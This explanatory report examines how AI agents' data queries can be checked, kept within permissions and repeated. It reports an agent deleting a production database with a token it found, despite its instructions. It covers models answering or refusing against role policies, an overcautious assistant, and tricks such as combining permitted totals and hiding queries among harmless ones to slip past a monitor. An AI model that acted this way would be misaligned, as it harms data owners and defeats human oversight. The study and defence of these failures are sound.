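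This study didn't include a group that saw the code, so it can't show that SQL would have worked better for the same people. For most of them, it probably wouldn't have. But a plain-language account can hide a mistake even from an expert. Suppose the shop's agent explains its answer by saying, "I matched North's orders to their refunds and added up the order values." That describes the correct query and the one that returns 140 equally well. The SQL shows whether the query uses EXISTS or a plain join, though a reader may overlook the difference.

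A search trail is somewhere in between. An auditor can reopen the five shop documents the agent read and redo the sum without knowing SQL, but this isn't practical with thousands of documents. The auditor could also miss the double count, since the agent may not have written out its sum. The trail is better for finding other mistakes, such as opening last year's price list, because the file name alone may reveal them.

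None of these studies compared how well people check the same answers when shown SQL, prose or a search trail. The claim that formal queries are easier to check is therefore mostly an inference from what each record contains. That inference is fairly strong for expert reviewers, who can test a query, but much weaker for the manager who asked the question.

### Correcting a query that someone can see

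Supporters of formal queries can reply that an auditor can at least find and correct a wrong query if it is visible. Once the auditor suspects the shop's query, they can list the joined rows, see that o1 appears twice, replace the join with EXISTS and get 100. They can also search the log for other queries that add up order amounts after joining the refunds table, and correct those answers. If they had only a prose answer of 140, they would have to redo the work and still wouldn't know where the extra 40 came from.

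The benchmark audits support this reply. Jin and colleagues could find so many faults only because the annotators had written their queries down, and anyone can rerun the corrected queries. The team's AI agent also made the work cheaper, at $0.44 per example on BIRD Mini-Dev. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the errors it flagged, and it caught 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise's experts had found without it. A company could use a similar agent to pick out suspicious queries for its auditors, as long as they expected some false alarms and missed errors.

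The quality of the checking model matters a lot. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) compared people's verdicts with those of GPT-4o mini, which was already judging queries in a working system. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini scored 0.42 on a random sample and 0.04 on a set chosen to include many disagreements. In that harder set, it wrongly flagged 77.1% of the queries that people considered faithful to the question. Two stronger models scored about 0.7. Three strong models that had to agree unanimously reached 0.79, but left about a tenth of the cases undecided.

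Running the agent several times and comparing its answers is an easier check, but it mostly measures consistency. An agent that writes the plain join every time will return 140 every time. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that, on difficult questions, agreement among a model's own attempts predicted correctness less well than a separate model that compared the question with the calculation in the SQL. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines a model's judgement with signals from the database to locate the clause that is probably wrong. The shop could similarly use an ordinary program that warns whenever a query adds up order amounts after a join that can repeat orders.

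Corrections can also improve later answers. Microsoft's engineers tested Databricks' Genie with descriptions of the data and got 69.23% accuracy. After three rounds of saving corrected queries and joins for Genie to reuse, they got 88.50%. Microsoft says this works best for known or repeated questions, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

All of this depends on someone reviewing the query. If nobody does, the wrong total goes into the manager's report just as it would with a prose answer, and the official-looking SQL may even discourage further questions. Ipeirotis and Zheng suggest keeping the generated query where a reader can check it, but they present this as a sensible default that still needs testing.

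The reviewer also needs the manager's original question, which an ordinary query log doesn't contain, to be stored with the query, and needs the shop's definition of a refunded order on that day. Without them, the reviewer can't tell whether the plain join was a mistake. If the shop paid a handling fee on every refund, in proportion to the order's value, and wanted the total that the fee applies to, then o1 should count twice and 140 would be correct.

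## Can access be kept within permission?

The manager may not have permission to see the total, whether the right one is 100 or 140. A company can check permission without knowing what the manager meant, because permission depends on which data a query uses and what the query does to them.

### Checking a query before it runs

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as analyst or administrator, instead of to individuals. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, treat each permission as a table, a column and an operation, such as reading or updating. A role's policy is the set of all these combinations that it may use. The check has three steps:

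1. Software parses the query.
2. It lists every combination of table, column and operation that the query needs.
3. It allows the query only if the role's policy contains all of them.

The shop's query for the value of North's refunded orders needs four permissions:

| Table | Column | Operation | Use in the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| orders | amount | read | the sum |
| orders | region | read | the condition on North |
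| orders | order_id | read | the link to refunds |
| refunds | order_id | read | the link to orders |

If the manager's role lacks permission to read the region column, the query fails, even though no region appears in the result. The list has to include columns used for joining, filtering, grouping and sorting, because any of them can affect the answer.

The same query and policy always give the same access decision, so an auditor who has both can repeat the check months later. A request in ordinary prose doesn't list the data to be accessed until a system turns it into a query.

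Even a reviewed, fixed function can return data the user isn't permitted to see if the agent sets its parameters. For example, an agent working for the North region's manager, who may see only North's data, could call `refunded_order_value(region = "South")` and get South's figure. To prevent this, the function must check the region against the user's permissions or take it from the user's login instead of from the agent.

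### Limiting rows, changes and identities

Column permissions can't express a rule such as "only your own region". An administrator could instead create a view that contains only North's orders, then give the manager's role permission to read the view but not the table behind it. This is simple, but a company with fifty regions might need fifty views.

Row-level security puts the rule on the table itself. In PostgreSQL, the shop could use a staff table that lists each login's region:

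```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_region ON orders FOR SELECT
USING (region IN (SELECT region FROM staff
                  WHERE login = current_user));
```

PostgreSQL then applies the condition to every query on the table, however the agent words it. By default the table's owner is exempt, so an agent that connects as the owner would see every row. A guide hosted by PGXN, a network for distributing PostgreSQL extensions, lists database controls for agents, including a separate role with minimal permissions, row-level security that also applies to the owner, and read-only transactions.

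The rule in this example depends on `current_user`, the login that sent the query. If the agent uses one shared login for everybody, the database can't distinguish North's manager from South's. Passing each user's identity to the database, as Oracle's product does, solves this. Some applications store the user's name in a session setting instead, but an agent that can run any SQL may be able to change that setting.

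Row-level security can also mislead the person asking. Suppose South's manager asks for the value of all refunded orders. The rule hides o1 and o2, so the query returns 50 instead of 150, with no error. The agent could easily report 50 as the total for the whole shop. Fei and Yang say such silent suppression is hard to debug. A missing column permission, by contrast, produces an error message.

### Read-only SQL and the review scores

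A read-only connection stops an agent from changing data but does not limit what it reads. The software consultancy Evil Martians discovered this with Ocean, an assistant in its internal staff application. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) explains that Ocean could run any single SELECT statement but could not change data. Staff could already see much of the information Ocean used.

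The company then moved its peer reviews into the same application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean had exposed them. Nobody was sure, so the team tested it on a demonstration dataset. They made an ordinary request for all active reviews, with the written feedback and scores. Ocean returned everything, along with the reviewers' names, which they hadn't requested. The application's rules about who could see a review still worked, but Ocean's SQL bypassed them by querying the database directly.

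The database was SQLite, which has no user roles or row-level security, so the team had to enforce permissions in the application. They kept SQL because employees asked questions that no developer could predict. Database views would have duplicated rules already in the application's code. Automatically rewriting every query to add the rules would have made privacy depend on a home-made tool.

The team declared which rows and columns of each table Ocean may show the current user. A parser lists the tables in every SQL query, and the application runs the query only if all of them are fully open. For a restricted table, Ocean has to use a second tool that accepts a table, some columns and a few exact filters, and the application adds the user's limits. Ocean can't use a table with no declaration, so a new table stays private until somebody adds one.

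This made Ocean less convenient. One question that combined reviews with project data took at least six tool calls, where previously a single join would have been enough. The parser follows PostgreSQL's grammar, but the database runs SQLite. Any statement that the two parse differently could bypass the check, so the team restricts Ocean to a tested subset of SQL that both accept.

Ocean also became too cautious and treated words such as "all" as attempts to get around the rules. When somebody asked for all current reviews, it said it had no tool for that. The team fixed this by explaining in Ocean's instructions that "all" means all the rows the user may see. Code still enforced the permissions, so they would have held even if Ocean had ignored the instructions.

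Platonov and Turner repeated the original request after the change, and the feedback and scores never reached the model. They also run privacy tests with real model calls, but these mostly cover failures the team had already thought of.

### A valid request that deleted a database

Permission to change data can do more damage. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

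The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The request deleted the volume that held the production data, along with the volume's backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The request was written in GraphQL, a formal query language, and contained one operation, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Any parser could have listed what the request would do, and a policy forbidding that operation could have stopped it. But the token gave access to the entire account, so Railway's system accepted the request. A formal request makes such a check possible, but somebody still has to write a narrow enough policy.

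Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault this was. Crane created the token to manage web domains, says nothing warned that it could also delete data, and complains that Railway's tokens can't be narrowed. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but accepts that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Railway's narrower tokens are limited to a particular workspace, project or environment, while Crane also wanted to limit which operations a token can perform.

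Crane wrote the post before Railway recovered the data, when PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup. Railway (2026) has since made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours. Its documentation also says that one command for deleting files on a volume requires a human and will not run for an AI agent. This restriction might not have helped in April, since the agent called Railway's interface directly instead of using the command-line program.

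Passing through the user's identity wouldn't have helped either, because Crane had permission to delete the volume. *Every agent is a database user* (Lamberts, 2026) summarises Microsoft's advice that an agent should have its own identity, start with no authority and receive only what the approved task needs. Lamberts runs a database services company, but the advice fits this case well. An agent should probably have only the permissions that the user holds and the task also requires.

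Cursor's agent also had written instructions not to take destructive actions unless the user asked. The deletion shows that these instructions didn't work as a control. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, but a list written after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a similar case in July, when Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one.

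### How well models follow a policy

Enforcement means that a system outside the model blocks forbidden requests, while compliance means that the model reads the rules and follows them. Fei and Yang accept that the database should enforce the rules, but they want to know how well models comply, because a blocked query leaves the user without an answer. A good assistant would recognise that a request is forbidden and either say so or find a permitted way to answer it.

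The dataset began with 3,160 questions from three text-to-SQL benchmarks: Spider, which is relatively easy; BIRD; and LiveSQLBench, which includes requests to change data. A language model invented plausible roles and policies for each of the 53 databases. Automatic checks rejected roles that were too similar or too restrictive, and at least three of four human annotators had to approve each set. Pairing questions with roles gave 21,502 test cases.

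To label each case, a parser listed the permissions that the gold query needed and compared them with the role's policy. The models saw the question, the schema and the policy, and either wrote SQL or refused. Each response has one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | What the policy said | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Allow | Wrote a permitted query with the right result |
| Wrong | Allow | Wrote a permitted query with the wrong result |
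| Over-refusal | Allow | Refused |
| Proper refusal | Deny | Refused |
| Violation correct | Deny, or allow but the model's query needed more than the role had | Wrote a query with the right result |
| Violation wrong | Deny, or allow but the model's query needed more than the role had | Wrote a query with the wrong result |

The violation rate is the share of all cases with either of the last two outcomes:

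| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning version) | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Snowflake's Arctic-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Cases the model should refuse | 47% | 65% | 76% |

Snowflake's small model is built specifically for text-to-SQL. Its rate on BIRD is almost the same as the share of cases it should have refused, which is what a model would score if it answered everything regardless of the policy. It wrongly refused only 0.07% of cases. The policy clearly did affect GPT-5's responses, but GPT-5's 10.5% rate on BIRD means it may have answered up to about one in six of the requests it should have refused.

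These rates overstate how often data would leak. Fei and Yang found that about two-thirds of the violations on BIRD by a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, used only columns that the role was allowed to read. The model should have refused because the gold query needed data the role could not read, but it built an answer from the permitted columns instead. A database would run such a query without breaking any permission, though the user would probably get the wrong answer.

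Some of these answers could be right. Suppose the manager asks which orders had a refund, and the gold query reads the order number from the orders table. A role with access only to refunds could get the same list from `refunds.order_id`, but the benchmark would still count this as a violation. The labels also depend on the gold queries being accurate, and Jin and colleagues found errors in about half of the BIRD examples they audited.

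Fei and Yang report that models violate policies more often on harder questions. GPT-5's violation rate on BIRD rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the hardest. But harder questions tend to use more columns, so more roles lack access to something the question requires. The violation rate of SQLCoder, a model that never wrongly refused a request, also rose, from 61% to 81%. Most of GPT-5's increase could therefore come from a larger share of forbidden requests. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

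### Why hiding the columns doesn't solve it

Removing forbidden columns from the schema that the model sees helped some models a little. DeepSeek's non-reasoning version had about half as many violations that used forbidden columns on BIRD, and its overall violation rate fell from 49.9% to 40.1%. But GPT-5-mini's rate more than doubled, from 12.7% to 26.8%.

With the full schema, GPT-5-mini could recognize that the question needed a forbidden column and refuse. It was more likely to answer from the remaining columns or guess a hidden column's name when the schema left out the forbidden columns. An obvious name such as `salary` is fairly easy to guess, but a database that enforces its own permissions will reject the query even if the guess is correct.

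Fei and Yang trained SQLCoder on examples of permitted and forbidden requests, and its violation rate on Spider fell from 50.4% to 5.6%. But after training, it wrongly refused 20.4% of all cases, and the share of permitted questions it answered correctly fell from 60.5% to 45.2%.

Another option is to have a second model check the SQL. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) found that this improved GPT-4o mini's F1 score for refusals from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. But they define a permitted query as one that refers only to permitted tables and columns. Ordinary software can test that exactly, so it isn't clear why anybody would use a model for this job.

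### Blocking forbidden columns as the model writes

A language model writes a query one token at a time, scoring every possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes software that changes these scores to enforce permissions. The software follows the grammar of the partly written query, and whenever the next token would name a column, it sets the score of every forbidden column to minus infinity so the model can't choose it. If no permitted column is left, the software stops and returns a refusal.

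Their policies also take account of how a query uses a column:

| Policy | Show values in the result | Use in joins and conditions | Use in a count, sum or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition only | No | Yes | No |
| Aggregate only | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No |

If the shop made `orders.amount` aggregate-only, the agent could write `SUM(o.amount)` but not list individual amounts. A rule that only controls whether a query may mention the column would have to allow or forbid both.

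The method had a leakage rate of zero on all the benchmarks and models tested. Claude Opus 4.5, when given only written instructions to follow the policy, violated it in 20.4% of the cases based on Spider and 17.8% of those based on BIRD. When software detected the violations and let the model try again up to three times, these rates fell to 0.5% and 5.0%.

A check that rejected every forbidden query would also achieve zero leakage with any model, so the more interesting result is how often the method produced a permitted query that ran. With a small Qwen model, it did so in 88.7% of the Spider cases, compared with 50.1% for the same model with instructions alone. The model often found a permitted alternative, such as an average instead of individual salaries, when it might otherwise have broken the rule or refused.

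A permitted query may still not answer the question. On questions that the policy allowed, a larger Qwen model with this method got the right result 48.2% of the time on Spider and only 18.2% on BIRD. The two smaller models were 5 to 18 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary prompting. The method also requires access to the model's token scores, so Miyamoto and colleagues could test it only on open models. It doesn't support several common SQL features, including window functions and CASE expressions.

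### Permissions for documents and files

Free-form retrieval has no list of columns to check, but the data store can still enforce permissions on documents. It can remove forbidden documents before or after ranking the results, and the choice affects both safety and the answer.

Suppose an employee is allowed to see only the documents for North's orders and refunds, which are o1, o2, r1, r2 and r3. The agent asks for the five best matches, and the search ranks o1, o3, r4, o2 and r1 highest. If the software filters by permission after ranking, it removes o3 and r4 and leaves three documents. The agent never sees r3, the refund on o2, and may answer 40. If the software filters first, the search covers only the five permitted documents and returns them all, so the agent has what it needs to reach 100.

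*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers filtering after retrieval insufficient on its own, because the store has already released the forbidden text and only one filter keeps it from the model. Filtering before retrieval is safer, but it usually relies on labels stored with each passage, so a change of policy can mean relabelling every affected passage. A company can also keep sensitive documents in a separate index, which gives strong protection, but documents that several groups share may need several copies.

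Filtering by permission can slow down embedding search or make it miss results, because a search index normally arranges passages by meaning, regardless of who may read them. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes indexes that group passages by access rights and duplicate some passages within a storage limit.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, reports a test in which row-level security reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both figures come from 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks, which could be chance. A better reason to trust row-level security is that the database removes forbidden rows before the search can return them.

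According to the survey, filters that judge meaning were less reliable. One confidentiality filter caught only about 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses a language model to decide what each role may see, was 85% accurate on a synthetic dataset. It might be useful as a second check, but a company couldn't accept that error rate for payroll files. Exact filters can also fail, because they depend on the labels. The survey reports that some systems remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong.

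If an agent has a command line, the company can give it an isolated environment that contains only the files the user may read, as Mintlify does with its simulated folders. But if the environment holds real copies, the agent can still read a file after the user loses permission to see it.

Document permissions are also coarser than column permissions. A database can show an employee's department and hide their salary. If both are in one email, the company has to show the whole email, withhold it, or produce an edited copy.

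None of these controls removes the risk of prompt injection, because the malicious text can be in a document that the user is allowed to read. If the agent follows that text, enforced permissions limit what it can fetch, but not where it sends information that the user is allowed to see.

### What permitted queries reveal together

An agent can also infer a forbidden fact from data its role is allowed to use. Fei and Yang give the example of a policy that hides salaries but allows access to hourly wages and hours worked. An agent can multiply the two to get the salary without failing the permission check. Their benchmark doesn't test for this.

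Sometimes the forbidden fact emerges only from several queries. Suppose a company with ten employees allows totals of salaries but not individual figures. An agent sends two queries:

```sql
SELECT SUM(salary) FROM employees;
-- 400,000

SELECT SUM(salary) FROM employees WHERE name <> 'Cara';
-- 352,000
```

The difference between the two totals is Cara's salary, 48,000. Each query returns only a total, and a rule that every total must cover at least three people wouldn't block them, because they cover ten and nine. Ang and colleagues' example of travel expenses works the same way. An agent could easily send both queries without any bad intention if someone asked how much Cara's departure would save.

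Conditions can reveal individual values too. If a policy lets the agent use salary in a condition but not display it, the agent can ask whether Cara earns more than 50,000, then more than 25,000, and so on. Seven questions can narrow a salary between 0 and 100,000 to a range of less than 1,000. The column policies that Miyamoto and colleagues propose don't prevent this because they check each query separately.

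*SAFENLIDB* (2025), which trains models to recognise such sequences, lists both techniques. It also lists mixing the important queries with many harmless ones to distract any monitor. Agents already send about a dozen queries for one question, so the two important ones could be hard to notice even if nobody is trying to hide them.

Free-form retrieval can also reveal restricted information through documents that the user is allowed to read. An employee might have access to a staff notice saying that Cara left in March and a budget showing that payroll fell by 4,000 a month. Together they reveal that her salary was 48,000 a year. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that language models can combine harmless passages in this way, so checking the user's identity before the search isn't enough. With SQL, a company at least has a precise record of which totals it has released,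 whereas with prose it would have to work out everything that a reader could infer from several documents.

### Checking each query against earlier ones

Query auditing in the technical sense means checking a new query against those the database has already answered, and refusing it if the answers together would reveal something forbidden. Unlike an ordinary log review, this check happens before the database answers. For totals, software can represent each query as the set of people it covers. For example, once the database has released the total for all ten employees, it refuses a total for any nine of them.

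Comparing queries in pairs isn't enough. Suppose the database releases three totals for Ada, Ben and Cara:

- Ada and Ben together earn 84,000.
- Ada and Cara together earn 88,000.
- Ben and Cara together earn 92,000.

Adding the last two totals and subtracting the first gives 96,000, which is twice Cara's salary. Working out any individual salary takes all three totals, which together reveal everyone's. The software therefore has to treat the whole history as a set of equations and check whether any combination of them isolates one person.

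A refusal can also reveal information. *Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) examines this problem. Suppose the agent has learned from the database that the highest salary among Ada, Ben and Cara is 48,000, and now asks for the higher of Ada's and Ben's salaries. If the answer is 44,000, releasing it would show that Cara earns 48,000, so the software refuses. If the answer is 48,000, releasing it would not reveal Cara's salary, so the software answers. A user who knows how the software works can infer from a refusal that Cara earns 48,000.

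Their solution is to decide whether to answer without using the true answer. The software uses only the earlier queries and answers, and refuses if any possible answer to the new query would reveal a salary. It would then refuse the question about Ada and Ben in both cases, and the user would learn nothing from the refusal. However, it also refuses questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

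A database could instead add small random errors to its answers, but these may not protect anyone if users can ask enough questions. Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) considers a database with one yes-or-no fact about each of n people. If it answers questions about arbitrary groups with errors much smaller than the square root of n, a program can reconstruct nearly all the facts from a manageable number of answers. With 10,000 people, preventing this would require errors of around 100. Errors that large may be acceptable in a broad statistic but not in a total that a finance team needs to be exact.

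Query auditing also depends on the software having a record of everything the user has learned. Two employees could each send one of the salary queries and compare answers. Cara's colleagues may already know some of the salaries, and an agent may have read others in a document. If the software pools everyone's queries to be safe, one person's harmless question can cause it to refuse the next person's.

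## Can the same access be repeated with the same result?

Suppose an auditor wants to check that the shop's database returned 100 on 1 December. They could rerun the logged SQL, which involves no model. They could also give the agent the manager's question again to see whether it writes the same SQL, or give it the same data to see whether it reaches the same answer. A formal query can make rerunning the SQL reliable, but what the agent asks and concludes still depends on the model.

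### Running the recorded query again

The rerun needs the data as it was at the time. A snapshot provides this for one moment, but a snapshot from midnight may not reproduce a query from 10:14, because somebody could have changed a row in between. A versioned table avoids the problem by keeping every state. Instead of overwriting a row, the database marks the old version as ended and adds a new one. If a clerk corrects the amount of o2 from 60 to 65 on 2 December, the table contains both versions:

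| order_id | region | amount | visible from | visible until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o2 | North | 60 | 1 December, 09:00 | 2 December, 11:00 |
| o2 | North | 65 | 2 December, 11:00 | |

The query for North's refunded orders now returns 105. If the auditor asks for the data as of 10:14 on 1 December, the database uses the older row and returns 100. The refunds table needs versions too, because a later refund could add another order to the total.

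The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, has turned this into a method for citing data that keeps changing. Rauber and Parsons (2025), in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, give the current version of its recommendations, which work roughly as follows:

1. The database keeps every version of the data and records when each change became visible.
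2. It stores the query and the time it ran.
3. It sorts the result in an unambiguous order and computes a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the result does.
4. It gives the query a lasting identifier. If somebody runs the same query again and gets the same result, it reuses the old identifier.
5. When somebody looks up the identifier, it reruns the query on the data as of the stored time and compares the checksums.

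The word "visible" in the first step matters because a clerk might enter a change at 10:13 but not commit it until 10:15. A query at 10:14 would miss the change, but a rerun that relied on the time of entry would wrongly include it.

The recommendations are for research data, but they would suit an agent's queries well. The organisation that holds the data is responsible for the rerun, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on whoever operates the agent. If that organisation moves to a new database system, it must also move the stored queries and check that they still give the same results. A checksum can show that a rerun gave a different result, but it can't recover the original.

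### Why the query text isn't enough

Some queries can return different results even on identical data. Suppose the agent asks for the two orders with the most refunds:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM refunds
GROUP BY order_id
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 2;
```

Order o1 has two refunds and comes first, but o2 and o3 have one each. The query doesn't specify which of them comes second, so the database may return either. Adding `order_id` to the end of the ORDER BY line breaks the tie.

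A query for refunds "in the last 30 days" often uses a function that looks up the current date. If an auditor reruns the logged query later, it covers a different 30-day period. Rauber and Parsons recommend limiting queries to functions that can be recomputed with the same result. The agent's software could also replace the function with the actual date before it sends the query.

A query's result can also depend on definitions outside the query. If the shop's view of refunded orders used the plain join on 1 December and a developer corrected it the next day, the same query on the same orders would return 140 before the correction and 100 after. The company therefore has to keep old versions of its views as well as its fixed functions.

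Permissions can also change the result. When the South region's manager asks for the total value of refunded orders, the query returns 50 because row-level security hides some rows. An auditor who can see every row would get 150 from the same query. To repeat the original access, the auditor has to run the query with the permissions the manager had that day, so the staff table that assigns managers to regions must be versioned too.

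Agents tend to send about a dozen queries to answer one question. If a clerk changes an order halfway through, the later queries may return different data from the earlier ones. Each query then needs its own timestamp, unless the agent reads everything from a single snapshot.

None of this helps much if the recorded request is in plain language. If someone sends "What were North's refunded orders worth?" to the second system again, a model writes the SQL again, and the new SQL may be different. The company has to save the SQL that the system ran. Even that isn't enough if the SQL contains semantic operators, which are query steps whose result a language model decides.

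### Repeating a search

Rauber and Parsons say that any access to data ultimately leads to a query, even opening a single file, so the same method should work for free-form retrieval. It works well for keyword search. If the company keeps a frozen copy of the folder, running grep for "refund" with the same options finds the same lines every time, so it is about as repeatable as SQL. But if the agent keeps only the first five lines, the result can depend on the order in which the program reads the files, just as a SQL result can vary when rows tie.

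Ranked keyword search is only guaranteed to return the same results if the whole collection stays the same, because a BM25 score depends on how rare a word is across the collection. Adding a hundred documents about refunds would make "refund" less distinctive and could reorder the old results.

Embedding search needs a longer record:

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The version of the document collection | New passages push old ones out of the results |
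| The division of documents into passages | The original passage may no longer exist as a unit |
| The embedding model and its numerical precision | The same text gets different numbers |
| The index itself, or everything needed to rebuild it identically | The search may examine different passages |
| The search settings, including filters and the number of results | The cut-off falls somewhere else |
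| The rule for breaking ties | Passages with equal scores change places |

Repeating a search is particularly difficult if an outside provider runs the embedding model and later withdraws it. The company would still have the embeddings of its passages but couldn't embed the old query to compare with them. Saving the query's embedding at the time of the search solves this and takes little storage.

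The index matters because most large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. An exact search compares the query's embedding with every passage's embedding, which is slow when there are millions. One approximate method divides the passages into clusters and searches only the few closest to the query. The clustering usually starts from random points, so a rebuild can draw the boundaries differently. If the document for refund r3 is near a boundary, it might be in a searched cluster before the rebuild and an unsearched one afterwards. The agent would then miss the refund on o2 and answer 40. Another method links each passage to similar ones and follows the links towards the query. Building the links also involves random choices, so the search may take a different route through a new index.

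In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) built several types of index five times each from the same stored embeddings. Every search returned the same documents in the same order. They had fixed the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so the experiment shows that approximate search can be perfectly repeatable if a company controls the rebuild. They report no results for rebuilds with different seeds.

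When Wang, Tallent and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, an average of about 80% of the original top 50 results remained. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so an exact search would be expected to lose about the same share. Approximation therefore probably explains little of the loss. The remaining results stayed in the same relative order, because adding a passage doesn't change the distance between the query and an existing passage.

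Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. In exact searches over 5,000 documents, any two of the three models tested shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. A company that upgrades its embedding model and discards the old one can therefore no longer repeat earlier searches, even if it has kept every document.

### Why a model's output varies

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the token with the highest score. In theory, this gives the same text every time.

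*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a language model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The company gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The replies diverged further after that, and the most common one occurred only 78 times.

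The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's scores come from a huge number of these additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

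Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's replies to the same prompt differ mainly because the server's batch size varies. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software arranges the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's reply can change with the number of other people using the model. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order instead. After the company rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

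This made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a later version for SGLang, another program for running models, reduced the slowdown from about 62% to 34%.

An auditor could use this to rerun an agent exactly, but only with the same model, software and type of hardware. A company that runs its own open model could keep all three, but one that uses a hosted model usually can't, since the provider decides how the server works and when to retire the model.

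### Whether SQL varies less than prose

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, compared SQL writing with answering questions from bank filings. They ran each of five models 16 times per condition, using fixed seeds and a fixed order for the retrieved passages. These are the shares of identical outputs:

| Model | SQL, temperature 0 | Documents, temperature 0 | SQL, temperature 0.2 | Documents, temperature 0.2 |
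|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 75% | 100% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 100% | 56% | 100% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31% | 12.5% |

For four of the models, this supports the argument for formal queries. But the SQL task used a small artificial database and fairly simple questions, and a short query can vary in fewer places than a paragraph. The test also counted any difference in wording as a mismatch, so two document answers could fail to match and still give the same facts. With only 16 runs, a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 81%.

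Khatchadourian and Franco work at IBM, which makes Granite. They conclude that small models are uniquely suited to regulated work because variation is built into the design of large ones. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment is strong evidence against this, since the 235-billion-parameter model it tested produced fully repeatable output after a change to the server software.

### Whether an agent takes the same steps

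Agents have more opportunities to vary because each step depends on the ones before it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave six models 19 tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, a common default.

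The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments they passed to the tools were less consistent, with a similarity of 0.69, which fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous. Their final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Yagubyan found that differences in arguments didn't predict mistakes because many were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization. This may not apply to SQL, because when an agent has a tool that runs any query, the whole query is an argument. One run could use EXISTS and another the plain join, and the record would show the same tool calls in the same order but answers of 100 and 140. A fixed function leaves less room for such differences because the agent fills in only the region.

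*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents that searched a fixed set of documents. Over ten runs of the same question at temperature 0.7, four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions. Longer tasks tended to produce more variation, which suggests that agents that explore a database with a dozen queries would be less consistent. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that this kind of count treats two runs as completely different even if one only has an extra step. An agent that checks the schema once in one run and twice in another would count as inconsistent, even if both runs end with the same query.

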